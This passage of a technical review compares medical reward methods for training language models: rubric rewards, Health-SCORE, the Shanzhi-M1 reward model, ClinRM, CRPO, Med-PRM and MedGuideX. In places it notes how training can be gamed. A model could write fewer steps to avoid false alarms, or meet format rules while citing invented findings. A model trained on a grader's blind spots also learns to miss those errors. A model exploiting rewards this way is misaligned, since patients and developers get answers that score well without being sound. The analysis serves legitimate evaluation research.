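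Removing the pitfalls raised the score to 38.4. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble predicting which mistakes matter, because this often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. This is the paper's most worrying result for medicine, since a rubric would list dangerous advice under pitfalls. Model-written rubrics seem to describe correct answers well but cover potential harms poorly.

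### Health-SCORE: 29 reusable criteria

Writing a new rubric for each question works best with a good reference answer, which many real questions lack. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) still describes producing rubrics that are both reliable and scalable as a key challenge. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), from the American health services company Optum, avoids writing new criteria by distilling physicians' existing ones into a short list that can serve many conversations.

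The team started from HealthBench's theme of health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes or interpreting laboratory results, because leading models scored lowest on it. An embedding model turned each physician-written criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program grouped criteria with similar lists. For example, one physician's criterion against inventing patient details and another's against inventing laboratory results both became part of a general rule against adding clinical information that the user didn't report. The team then inspected the clusters by hand, removed outliers and ended up with 29 criteria.

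Some of the 29 criteria, such as the one against unsafe or conflicting advice, would suit almost any medical answer. Others are much narrower, even though they are called reusable. One is that the answer should provide a combination therapy, which is right for some diseases but bad advice in most conversations.

The method therefore depends on choosing the right criteria for each question. A language model rates the relevance of all 29 criteria from 1 to 5, and the method keeps those above a fixed threshold. An average of 11.5 remain, close to the 10.5 that physicians wrote per conversation. The grader then adds a point for each desirable criterion the answer meets and subtracts a point for each undesirable one, and the code normalizes the total. Every criterion counts equally, so good formatting can cancel out harmful advice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward ignores differences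 in severity.

Models scored much higher when trained with selected criteria than with all 29. Qwen3-8B, a newer small model from Alibaba, scored 34.5 on health data tasks with selected criteria and 5.1 with all of them. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 41.6 with selected criteria and 27.9 with all of them. The selector's choices agreed with the physicians' rubrics 83% of the time, and this hardly changed with the model or the prompt. If that rate applies to each criterion separately, about five of the 29 decisions per conversation differ from the physicians'. A physician may have left out something relevant, so not all of these differences are errors, but a wrongly selected treatment criterion would reward the wrong treatment.

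### Health-SCORE against other rewards

Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on conversations held out from training, using the physicians' original criteria with GPT-4.1 as the grader. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Reward used to train Qwen3-8B | Score on health data tasks |
|---|---|
| One criterion: follows the user's instructions | 27.8 |
| Criteria retrieved from existing rubrics | 30.7 |
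| Rubric written by GPT-4.1 for each question | 32.1 |
| Health-SCORE, selected criteria | 34.5 |

Using the physicians' case-specific criteria as the reward gave about the same result as using Health-SCORE. The team trained each model once, so differences of two or three points are uncertain.

Health-SCORE also reports results on HealthBench Hard and on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark of 2,069 clinical questions with its own criteria for safety and effectiveness. CSEDB is the better test of whether the 29 criteria carry over to other benchmarks, because HealthBench Hard comes from the same benchmark as the criteria. Health-SCORE scored highest on CSEDB for both model sizes.

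The model trained with Health-SCORE gave shorter answers, averaging 364 tokens, than the original model (683) or the one trained on physicians' criteria (425), so longer answers can't explain the gains. One of the 29 criteria penalizes verbosity, which probably helped keep the answers short.

In one example, a user asked the model to write up a child's ear infection as a SOAP note, a standard format that separates what the patient reports, what the clinician finds, the diagnosis and the plan. The original Qwen3-32B added examination findings that the user had never mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25, where the maximum is 1. After training, the model kept to the reported facts and scored 0.82.

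### The criteria as instructions

Reusable criteria can also go into the prompt, so that the model sees them before it answers. A case-specific rubric is unsuitable for the prompt because it would give away the answer. For example, a model told to name a particular CT scan no longer has to work out which scan is best.

Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the selected criteria without training it further. On health data tasks, its scores rose from 22.5 to 49.7 for context awareness and from 54.2 to 65.2 for communication. Accuracy rose less, from 64.4 to 68.6. The results were nearly the same when o3 replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader.

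Part of this gain may come from showing the model the marking scheme. Several of the 29 criteria deal with missing information, and some still contain instructions to a grader, as if copied almost unchanged from HealthBench. A prompt that includes them therefore gives the model information about what the test rewards as well as what makes a good answer. Developers should still try prompting first, since it can provide much of the improvement and uses far fewer resources than reinforcement learning.

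The team also put criteria into the model's prompt during training and found that this made learning faster and steadier. Some of the improvement they credit to the reward may therefore come from the prompt.

### Savings in effort

Yang and colleagues compare effort but give no monetary cost. Two domain experts checked Health-SCORE over several weeks, while HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months. This comparison overstates the saving, because Health-SCORE is built from the criteria those physicians wrote. Health-SCORE does save effort for a developer who wants to train on new questions of a similar kind, but a developer entering a field without expert criteria would first have to pay for them to be written.

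### Case-specific or reusable criteria

Both teams found that a few broad criteria make a weak reward. The four general criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which ask for correct, complete, concise and useful answers, did no better than a judge with no criteria. They scored 29.0 in the experiment on HealthBench conversations, while case-specific rubrics scored 37.2. Health-SCORE also beat a fixed set of five criteria based on HealthBench's axes.

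The two papers differ on how closely a criterion has to fit the case, which probably depends on what the criterion measures. The criterion about the CT scan supplies the medical fact, so even a weak grader can check it by reading the answer. One of Health-SCORE's criteria is whether the answer makes the correct diagnosis according to the latest guidelines, which a grader can't judge without knowing the diagnosis. Reusable criteria should work best for faults that are visible in the conversation itself, such as invented findings or gaps that the answer ignores.

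GPT-5's results fit this explanation. Accuracy had less room to improve than context awareness, but the criteria also closed a smaller share of its gap to a perfect score, 12% compared with 35% for context awareness. Reusable criteria may suit health data tasks, where much of the work is reporting given information faithfully, better than questions about diagnosis or treatment.

Health-SCORE's lead over model-written rubrics doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-4.1 wrote those rubrics from the question alone, and Gunjal and colleagues found that such rubrics were about four points weaker than ones written from a reference answer. A fairer comparison would use rubrics written from a good reference answer. Until someone runs that comparison, it seems sensible to use case-specific criteria for medical facts and reusable ones for everything else.

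### What physicians checked

Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria used for both papers' main results, but language models did all the grading. Neither team had physicians judge the trained models' answers.

| Claim | Human check | Model check |
|---|---|---|
| The rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* capture what matters in an answer | None on the rubrics themselves | o3-mini or GPT-4o wrote them from reference answers |
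| Training on those rubrics improves answers | Physicians wrote the test criteria | GPT-4o-mini graded the answers |
| Health-SCORE's criteria preserve the meaning of the originals | Two domain experts reviewed 500 pairings | An embedding model supplied the first grouping |
| Health-SCORE selects relevant criteria | Comparison with physicians' existing rubrics | A language model made each selection |
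| Health-SCORE improves answers | Physicians wrote the test criteria | GPT-4.1 graded the answers, with o3 as a second grader for GPT-5 |

The evidence for *Rubrics as Rewards* is weaker here, because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing. The test therefore can't reveal kinds of error that the grader overlooked in training. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk for the prompted GPT-5 by repeating the grading with o3, although two OpenAI models may miss the same errors. Their two domain experts came from the research lab, and the paper doesn't describe them as physicians. The experts' instructions were also lenient, since they counted a specific criterion as matching a general one if it related to one important part of the general criterion.

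Gunjal and colleagues also report that rubrics bring graders closer to human preferences, especially small graders. They took answers that clinicians had vetted, had o3 make each one worse, and counted how often a grader rated the original higher. People checked that the altered versions were worse, but they were not asked to choose between two ordinary answers. The test shows that a rubric helps a grader notice deliberate damage, which is easier than choosing between two plausible answers from the same model, as a grader must do throughout training.

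## Shanzhi-M1 and ClinRM: reward models trained to score several medical qualities

Both of those systems used a general-purpose language model to grade every answer during training, which quickly becomes expensive. With explicit aggregation, one pass through Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set requires about 2.4 million verdicts. Some teams instead train a reward model once, on answers that already have scores, and use it in place of the grader.

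In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for doing this in medicine. They work at a medical data company in Shanghai and used their method, MR-RML, to turn Alibaba's Qwen3-32B into a medical model named Shanzhi-M1.

### The case for a separate reward model

Their most convincing argument is that a trained reward model needs less compute, since it outputs a number directly instead of writing out a verdict on each criterion. They also expect its scores to be more consistent than a grader's, but that advantage mattered more in 2025, because current graders rarely change their verdicts when they regrade the same answer.

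Jin and colleagues also argue that medicine needs a separate score for each quality, such as accuracy, safety, compliance with medical standards, and empathy. (Whether a model can judge empathy reliably is a separate question.) A single score doesn't show whether an accurate reply is cold or a kind one is dangerous. How much each quality matters also depends on the situation. In an emergency, they want the reward to favour judging the urgency correctly and giving prompt warnings. For a chronic disease, they want it to favour complete follow-up advice and help with sticking to treatment.

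A reward model is harder to correct than a rubric, though. If a guideline changes, a developer can edit one line of a rubric, but a reward model stores its standards in its weights and has to be trained further on new examples. Jin and colleagues cite frequently changing guidelines as a reason for their approach, but leave real-time adaptation to such changes for future work.

### From a grid of standards to ranked answers

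MR-RML starts from a three-way grid of quality dimensions, scenarios and disciplines. Each dimension, such as information quality or diagnostic reasoning, has several sub-dimensions. Scenarios include emergency triage and follow-up after surgery, and disciplines include pharmacy and paediatrics. Experts help define and check these standards. Jin and colleagues don't report how many dimensions, scenarios or disciplines they used, or how many questions resulted.

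For each cell of the grid, a language model writes a question that tests a particular sub-dimension. A language model then writes the criteria. One published example is the earlier question about a three-year-old on acetaminophen and a combined cold medicine. For drug interactions, the answer must point out that both products contain acetaminophen and that the accumulated dose can damage the liver.

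Each question then gets several answers of deliberately different quality. A model with access to authoritative guidelines writes the good ones, and a general medical model writes the medium ones. The team makes the poor ones by spoiling an answer by hand, for instance by removing the interaction warning or changing a dose. A strong model such as GPT-4 scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each sub-dimension, and each dimension's score is the sum of its sub-dimension scores.

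For each dimension, the method keeps the highest-scoring answer, the lowest-scoring one and a random one from in between. The same answer can therefore be kept as the best for accuracy and the worst for communication.

Once the experts have set the standards, the rankings depend entirely on the scoring model. If that model regularly misses a type of error, the reward model will learn to miss it too. The spoiled answers are also an easy case, like the deliberately worsened answers in Gunjal and colleagues' test.

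### Scores as positions along an axis

The reward model contains an encoder, a network that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers). It encodes the question together with the answer, and separately encodes a short description of the dimension, such as "accuracy and safety of medication advice". The description's vector defines an axis. The answer's score on dimension *i* is its projection onto that axis, meaning how far it reaches in the axis's direction:

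$$s_i = \frac{v_{\text{answer}} \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Real vectors have many more numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the description of medication safety has the vector (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Answer | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | (1, 3) | (3 + 12)/5 = 3 |
| Medium | (2, 1) | (6 + 4)/5 = 2 |
| Poor | (3, −1) | (9 − 4)/5 = 1 |

Distance from the axis doesn't affect the score. An answer at (5, 0) would also score 3, although it is four times as far from the axis as the good answer. This is reasonable, since the rest of the vector has to carry information about the other dimensions. But the training formula has no term that keeps the axes apart. If the descriptions of accuracy and safety have nearly parallel vectors, the two scores will measure nearly the same thing.

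Training adjusts the encoder until the three answers are in the right order. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, a standard penalty for comparisons in pairs. If the better answer leads by a gap δ, the loss is

$$L(\delta) = \log(1 + e^{-\delta})$$

This is large when the order is wrong and approaches zero as the lead grows. Let *a* be the gap between the good and medium answers and *b* the gap between the medium and poor ones. The total loss for one dimension is

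$$L(a) + L(b) + L(a+b) + \lambda\,\big[L(a+b) - L(a) - L(b)\big]^2$$

The squared part is the "geometric constraint" in the paper's title, and λ sets its strength. Jin and colleagues say the constraint keeps the medium answer's score between the other two and stops the gaps from becoming extreme. Some worked values suggest that it does only the first.

| Scores (good, medium, poor) | Sum of the three comparison losses | Geometric penalty before λ |
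|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3, 2.8, 1 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| 9, 6, 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Moving the medium answer away from the middle raises the penalty, as intended. Tripling all the gaps nearly removes it, although the penalty is supposed to discourage large gaps. The algebra shows that this isn't a quirk of the example, because the size of the expression in square brackets equals

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\cosh\frac{a-b}{2}}{\cosh\frac{a+b}{2}}\right)$$

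The function cosh is smallest at zero and grows in both directions, so for a given total gap, the penalty is lowest when *a* and *b* are equal. When the answers are in the right order, widening either gap always lowers the penalty.

The ordinary comparison losses already have both effects, so the geometric term strengthens those effects without adding a new kind of constraint. It might still help in practice, and testing that would require training a second reward model with λ set to zero. Jin and colleagues write that their constraint is "significantly superior" to conventional reward-model training, but they give no figures for such a comparison.

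### Adding the scores together

The separate scores don't last long. During reinforcement learning, which uses GRPO, the reward for an answer is the plain sum of its dimension scores. This is at odds with the argument that priorities differ between situations. Suppose two replies to a possible emergency get these scores:

| | Triage | Communication | Plain sum | Sum with triage counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
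| Reply A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Reply B | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

Under the plain sum, training favours the reply that is better written but worse at judging urgency. The grid already records each question's scenario, so weights that vary by scenario would have been easy to add.

An unweighted sum doesn't give the dimensions equal influence, because the training loss fixes the order of the answers but not the scale of the scores. If a group's answers differ by 3 points on communication and by 0.5 on accuracy, communication will mostly decide the ranking. A developer could prevent this by standardizing each dimension's scores within the group before adding them.

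Equal weights are common in later work too. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) describes a model trained on several equally weighted clinical criteria. Equal weighting is a defensible default when nobody knows the right weights, but Jin and colleagues had argued that the right weights vary.

### Shanzhi-M1's results

Shanzhi-M1 scored 62.7 on HealthBench and 44.7 on HealthBench Hard. Jin and colleagues report these as improvements of 45% and 85% over Qwen3-32B, which implies that Qwen3-32B scored about 43 and 24. In their comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.8 on the full benchmark. They also say that Shanzhi-M1 narrowly beat the best open rival, but they give the rival's score as 62.7 too. The rival was probably Baichuan-M2, a Chinese medical model that scored 60.1 according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site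 TMTPost.

These gains are large for a model of this size, and the whole procedure clearly works on HealthBench, but it is much less clear that the reward model produced the improvement. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained Qwen3-32B to imitate the highest-scoring answer to each question, and a model with access to guidelines had written many of the candidate answers. This imitation stage could account for much of the improvement. Jin and colleagues report no score for the model after that stage, and none for a version trained with an ordinary grader or a single-score reward model.

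The paper also has no physician ratings of Shanzhi-M1's answers and doesn't report how long they are, though length alone can raise HealthBench scores. The model's best theme was emergency referrals, where it scored 74.3. Jin and colleagues say it leads in five scenarios, but the table for this claim lists only Shanzhi-M1's own scores. The table also omits health data tasks, where leading models tend to do worst.

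They claim to cut the cost of expert labour by more than 90%, because experts define and check the standards but no longer label large numbers of answers. A saving of this kind is plausible, but they report no hours or costs for either approach, so the 90% is hard to assess. They also don't say whether expert labels would have produced a better reward model.

### ClinRM: scoring clinical errors one by one

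A psychiatry project tested its reward model more thoroughly. In *Evaluating an evidence-guided reinforcement learning framework in aligning light-parameter large language models*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model called ClinRM and used it to improve small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Their training method, ClinMPO, is GRPO with ClinRM's scores as the reward. They published a first version early in 2026 and later revised the method and the results. The figures here come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

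ClinRM is an 8-billion-parameter language model that writes out a score for each criterion. Its input is the question, the answer options, the correct answer and the response to score, including the reasoning. Five psychiatry experts designed the scoring standard, using an Oxford textbook as a reference.

| Criterion | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and mechanisms of the illness | 0 | +2 |
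| Identification of symptoms | 0 | +2 |
| Interpretation of examinations and tests | 0 | +2 |
| Comparison of possible diagnoses | 0 | +2 |
| Treatment plan | 0 | +2 |
| Clear and concise language | −1 | +1 |
| Organization and logic | −1 | +1 |

The reward is the sum of the criterion scores and ranges from −2 to 12. Lin and colleagues say that this gives clinical content more influence than presentation, and in total it does, since clinical criteria account for 10 of the 14 points between the worst and best scores. But under GRPO only the difference between a criterion's two possible scores matters, and that is 2 points for every criterion, so clear language counts as much as a safe treatment plan.

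In the first version, a clinical error scored −2, an irrelevant criterion 0 and a correct statement 2, so each clinical criterion could shift the reward twice as much as clear language could. That version also scored wrong statements differently from missing ones, a distinction that helped in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but the revised standard gives both a zero.

The training examples came from 4,474 psychiatry publications, including guidelines, systematic reviews, trials and case reports. The team sampled them in proportion to a standard hierarchy of medical evidence. GPT-5 extracted the main findings, wrote multiple-choice questions with answers and explanations, and wrote altered versions of the explanations to target particular criteria. Each of the 18,569 resulting examples included scores and the reasons for them.

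Five experts checked a random sample of 1,857 examples against the source publications and found 83.1% acceptable. If the sample is representative, about 3,100 of the training examples are faulty. Few developers publish such a figure for model-written training data. The judge model in *MLB* (2026), a benchmark of clinical applications, instead learned from about 19,000 examples annotated by experts. Its kappa against human verdicts was 0.81, though on different tasks from ClinRM's.

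### Results on difficult psychiatry questions

Lin and colleagues collected 8,849 psychiatry questions from public exam collections and had 13 language models answer them. Questions that at least nine models got right became the training set. The other 1,737 became the test set, so low scores on it are expected. Each small model first learned from worked answers to the training questions and then went through reinforcement learning with either ClinRM or a plain reward for choosing the right option.

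| Qwen3 model size | Original | After imitation | Plain answer reward | ClinRM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.1% | 23.5% | 23.8% | 24.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.8% | 26.2% | 25.9% | 26.8% |
| 4 billion | 24.8% | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| 8 billion | 28.3% | 30.7% | 31.0% | 32.4% |

ClinRM beat the plain reward at every model size, which is some evidence that it helps, but the margins are small. For the largest model, the lead is 23 questions out of 1,737, which could be chance. Lin and colleagues report significance tests against the original models but not against the plain reward. More than half of the largest model's improvement came from the imitation stage.

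The study also compares the models with 300 medical students, who averaged 30.9%. The students had completed psychiatry training but were not yet licensed, so their score is weak evidence of how the model compares with psychiatrists. The team's selection method may also have concentrated faulty questions in the test set, because most models will "fail" a question whose answer key is wrong. Experts reviewed a random 30% of the whole collection, so they may have caught only some of the faulty questions.

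### What clinicians confirmed

Three clinicians compared the reasoning of the original 8-billion-parameter model with that of the ClinRM-trained one on 521 test questions, without knowing which was which. They rated the ClinRM-trained model better on clinical accuracy and completeness for 48.9% of the questions and worse for 22.3%. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score from an automatic grader. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ClinRM, because the clinicians didn't see answers from the model trained with the plain reward.

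The clinicians' ratings were also unusually consistent. Kappa for the five types of clinical error ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, compared with about 0.36 in the HealthBench data. Agreement was probably easier because the clinicians could see the correct answer and were looking for specific kinds of error.

The team then checked whether ClinRM picked the same response as most of the clinicians. This comparison leaves out every pair that either ClinRM or the clinicians rated as a tie, which is more than half of the 521 pairs for each quality.

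| Quality | Pairs counted | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and completeness | 205 | 71.7% |
| Clear and concise language | 152 | 100% |
| Organization and logic | 72 | 97.2% |

The results look excellent for presentation and fair for clinical content. But one response in each pair came from a model trained to score well with ClinRM, so ClinRM would be expected to prefer it. Judged by the clinicians' average ratings and excluding ties, a rule that always chose the trained model would have been right about 69% of the time on clinical accuracy. ClinRM's 71.7% is barely better, and its 95% confidence interval (65.5% to 78.2%) includes 69%.

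The perfect agreement on language may have the same explanation. The original model tends to go back and forth between options at length, so the trained model's rationale is easy to prefer. In a better test, clinicians would rank several responses from the same model, as ClinRM has to during training.

### Separate scores without human labels

Gu and colleagues avoid both human labels and a trained reward model. Their method, CRPO, computes the scores with fixed rules while training a 3-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions:

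$$R = 10 \times \text{accuracy} + \text{clinical reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{consistency}$$

Accuracy is 1 if the model picks the right option and 0 otherwise. Clinical reasoning earns 1 point if the response has a marked analysis section followed by a marked conclusion. The analysis must have an intuitive part and an analytical part. The response earns another 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. Consistency is the share of tokens that count as relevant, which discourages the model from switching languages.

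These rules take few resources to apply, and anyone can repeat them. But they measure layout, which Gu and colleagues use as a stand-in for faithfulness and comprehensiveness. A conclusion that refers back to an invented finding can still receive the extra half point.

The factor of 10 gives accuracy limited protection because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With five responses per question, one correct response among four wrong ones gets an advantage of +2 if they are otherwise equal. If all five are wrong and only one refers back to its analysis, that response also gets +2. The model therefore learns mainly about format from questions that are too hard for it. Rewarding format also gives GRPO something to learn from when an accuracy reward alone would leave all five responses tied.

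CRPO nevertheless did better than the plain reward. On the MedMCQA exam questions, which the team didn't use for training, accuracy was 46.8% for the original model, 49.9% with the plain reward and 55.1% with CRPO. Accuracy reached 58.1% when the model first learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked answers. Asking for structured reasoning seems to have helped these small models find the right answer, whether or not it made the reasoning more faithful.

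Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5 judged the reasoning by counting accurate claims and hallucinations, meaning unsupported or invented ones. On MedQA, another exam collection, the results per response were:

| Model | Accurate claims | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.38 | 0.69 |
| Plain reward | 6.85 | 1.21 |
| CRPO | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 examples, then CRPO | 12.95 | 0.76 |

CRPO produced fewer hallucinations per response than the plain reward but slightly more than the original model. The final model made about twice as many accurate claims as the original, so hallucinations per accurate claim fell by almost half. No clinicians took part in the evaluation, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the counts, which were made by models, may not match human judgement.

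## Med-PRM and MedGuideX: turning clinical guidelines into a training signal

Gu and colleagues' rules reward a response for having an analysis section, whatever the analysis contains. A process reward scores the content of each reasoning step, so it needs a standard for correct medicine. Clinical guidelines are an obvious candidate. Med-PRM gives guideline passages to a model that judges reasoning steps, while MedGuideX rewrites guideline recommendations as small computer programs.

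### How Med-PRM scores a step

Labelling the steps is the hard part of building a process reward. Physicians could label each one, but this is slow and expensive. The usual shortcut, borrowed from mathematics, is to have a model finish the reasoning several times from a given step and score that step by how often the model reaches the correct answer. On hard questions, this method gives sound early steps low scores because the model makes unrelated mistakes later.

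In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model judge each step against medical texts. They sampled 16 worked answers to each of 11,678 exam questions. A search program then retrieved 100 passages from each of four collections: clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, a clinical reference work called StatPearls, and texts on rare diseases. It kept the 32 most relevant passages, cut to about 3,000 tokens. They call the rewards "guideline-verified" in the paper's subtitle, but the deciding passage may often have come from a textbook.

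Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash received the passages, the question, the correct answer and the worked answer, and gave each step a 1 or a 0. The labelling cost about $20. In one example, a patient has double vision, weight loss and an enlarged thyroid. The early steps of the worked answer correctly point to thyroid disease, but later steps attribute the eye symptoms to overactive sympathetic nerves and lead to the wrong option. A retrieved passage explains that double vision comes from the autoimmune eye disease seen in Graves' disease. Gemini marked the early steps correct and the last two wrong, as medical experts did. The older shortcut gave the early steps low scores too.

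The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on these labels. The resulting reward model sees the passages but not the correct answer, and it outputs the probability that each step is correct. A worked answer scores only as well as its weakest step:

$$R = \min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_K)$$

Five steps at 0.95 and one at 0.10 therefore give a score of 0.10. This suits medicine, where one overlooked allergy can make an otherwise sound plan unsafe, but a good answer can also score low if one of its steps is misjudged.

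To check the labels, a physician and two senior medical students marked 180 steps from six questions. Gemini's labels had a correlation of 0.74 with theirs on easier questions and 0.71 on hard ones. For the older kind of label, the correlation was 0.64 to 0.70 on easier questions and 0.31 to 0.34 on hard ones. These results support the labelling method, but they don't test the trained reward model, which works without the correct answer.

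### Choosing among 64 answers

Yun and colleagues mainly used Med-PRM to choose among sampled answers. Suppose a model answers a question five times. It picks option E three times, with Med-PRM scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and option C twice, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. A majority vote selects E. Taking the highest-scoring answer selects C, and so does a weighted vote, which adds the scores for each option (1.6 for C and 0.9 for E).

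The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The three selection rules use 64 samples per question. On the last two benchmarks, the model must name a diagnosis without answer options.

| Benchmark | One answer | Majority vote | Highest score | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, four options | 70.9 | 74.9 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| MedQA, five options | 65.2 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 73.5 |
| MedMCQA | 61.6 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 66.4 |
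| MMLU, medical subjects | 79.0 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 83.3 |
| DDXPlus | 68.8 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| AgentClinic, journal cases | 35.8 | 49.2 | 57.5 | 53.3 |
| AgentClinic, MedQA cases | 72.0 | 75.2 | 76.6 | 77.1 |
| **Average** | **64.8** | **70.0** | **72.4** | **72.7** |

About two-thirds of the improvement comes from sampling many answers and voting, which needs no reward model. Med-PRM adds another 2.6 points on average. Its largest gain over voting is 8.3 points on the journal cases, but the scores there are consistent with a test of only 120 cases, so that gain would be ten cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash provided the training labels and also graded the open diagnoses in the test.

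Removing retrieval lowered the average under both selection rules. The paper plots the loss as a gap between curves but gives no numbers for it. Even without retrieval, Med-PRM beat reward models trained on the older labels, so part of its advantage comes from having a language model judge the steps.

Retrieval can also fail because the search query includes one of the worked answers, which the program picks at random outside training. If that answer has the wrong diagnosis, the search can return passages about the wrong disease. Searching is also hardest when the diagnosis is still open. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five reference articles by title for each case. The right article was among them for 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of cases that asked for possible diagnoses.

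Med-PRM did less well as a training signal. Yun and colleagues trained Llama to imitate the worked answers that Med-PRM scored highest, rather than using the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. Llama's average accuracy with a single answer fell from 64.8% to 62.9%. With the weighted vote, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, at 73.5% compared with 72.7%.

### False alarms and later process rewards

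Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the released Med-PRM independently in *MedPRMBench*. Their benchmark has 6,500 questions, each with a sound chain of reasoning and a copy containing planted errors, and physicians reviewed the step labels. Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the wrong steps, slightly more than GPT-5.4. But it also rejected many correct steps (about 60%, the published figures imply), so its macro F1 was only 0.56, against 0.75 for GPT-5.4.

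This would be a serious problem in training because, under the weakest-step rule, even a 5% false-alarm rate per step would lower the scores of about 40% of sound ten-step answers. A model could then raise its reward by writing fewer steps, since each step adds another chance of a false alarm.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a reward model on their own physician-reviewed examples. It reached a macro F1 of 0.87 and wrongly flagged only 2% of the sound reasoning chains, although it was tested on the same kind of errors it was trained on. It still missed nearly half of the skipped prerequisites and about a third of the skipped safety checks. Omissions are hard to catch by judging one step at a time because the missing step isn't there to judge.

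Detecting planted errors may be an easy test here too. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2025) reports a reward model that distinguished correct clinical notes from flawed ones 98.8% of the time, but picked the note physicians preferred only 56.2% of the time.

Later projects use process scores in reinforcement learning. *MAPLE* (2026) uses step scores to weight a vote among the model's own answers, then rewards the model for giving the winning answer. *FaithMed* (2026) rewards the steps directly. Its grader applies criteria from evidence-based medicine that fit each step, such as whether the model searches for evidence well or appraises what it finds. *Beyond Outcome Verification* uses fixed rules instead of a grader, for the single task of assessing the risk of bias in medical studies. The trained model's F1 was up to 20% higher than that of leading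 models and 6.5% higher than with a reward for the final answer alone.

Training a model to follow a guideline's steps can also make its answers less accurate. Bhatt and Zitnik trained one version of Qwen3-14B to imitate correct answers and another to imitate both correct answers and annotated guideline routes. Adding the routes raised guideline adherence from 53.1 to 71.3 but lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 64.0. Reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the annotated route brought accuracy back only to 68.2. Their method, GUIDER, avoids this trade-off, but it compares routes by shared words and can miss that two phrasings describe the same decision.

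### MedGuideX: recommendations as programs

Computers ran clinical guidelines long before language models existed. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) mentions early systems such as Arden Syntax and PROforma, which applied decision rules to structured patient data. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (2025) says such systems don't scale because experts had to encode the rules largely by hand.

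*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to encode the guidelines. It started with 37,970 documents and kept 841 American guidelines after removing poor-quality and duplicate ones. A language model extracted 3,796 usable recommendations and turned each into a decision tree. The trees that passed an automatic check became 2,793 Python functions. Each function takes facts about a patient and returns the guideline's recommendation.

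The checks confirm, for example, that every branch leads to a result and that the function runs. They are better at catching broken programs than misread guidelines. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) warns that many statements in guidelines, such as committee comments, only look like recommendations. People therefore checked 1,160 extracted recommendations for the benchmark.

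### One rule with one fact changed

A rule for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, shows how such a function works. The rule comes from an older, undated edition of the BMJ Best Practice article on established atrial fibrillation, which *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* condenses into a decision tree. It isn't a MedGuideX rule and may be out of date.

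| Established atrial fibrillation? | Patient unstable? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | The rule doesn't apply |
| Yes | Yes | Synchronized cardioversion (an electric shock timed to the heartbeat) |
| Yes | No | Control of the heart rate, anticoagulant tablets and treatment of risk factors |

Unlike an ordinary question, which gives both facts and asks for the recommendation, a changed-fact question leaves one out. It might describe a stable patient for whom the rule recommends rate control, anticoagulants and treatment of risk factors, then ask what the rule would recommend if the patient were unstable. The model has to work out that the patient has atrial fibrillation, keep that fact, change "stable" to "unstable" and answer "cardioversion".

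Shen and colleagues kept only changes that alter the recommendation, removing 788 of 7,993 candidates. This prevents a model from succeeding by repeating the earlier answer, but it could also teach the model that a changed fact always changes the decision, which isn't true of real patients.

The functions supply both training data and a reward. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate written explanations for a balanced mix of ordinary and changed-fact questions. In the second, it is trained with GRPO on the ordinary questions only. A response receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the function's output, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if the format is wrong. The team also built a reward for the changed-fact questions but left it out of the final model, which did best without it.

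This reward doesn't check the reasoning, so a response that recommends cardioversion for a bad reason gets full credit. To check more, a grader could extract the patient facts and the recommendation from a response, run the same function on those facts and compare its output with the recommendation. The grader might still misread the response, but it wouldn't need medical knowledge.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) suggests that programs and language-model graders work well together. When errors were planted in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks, a rule-based checker caught 71% of them, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two combined caught 97%. The checker also flagged nine of 587 unaltered runs that had passed the benchmark's own grader. In those nine runs, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory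 result that would justify that decision.

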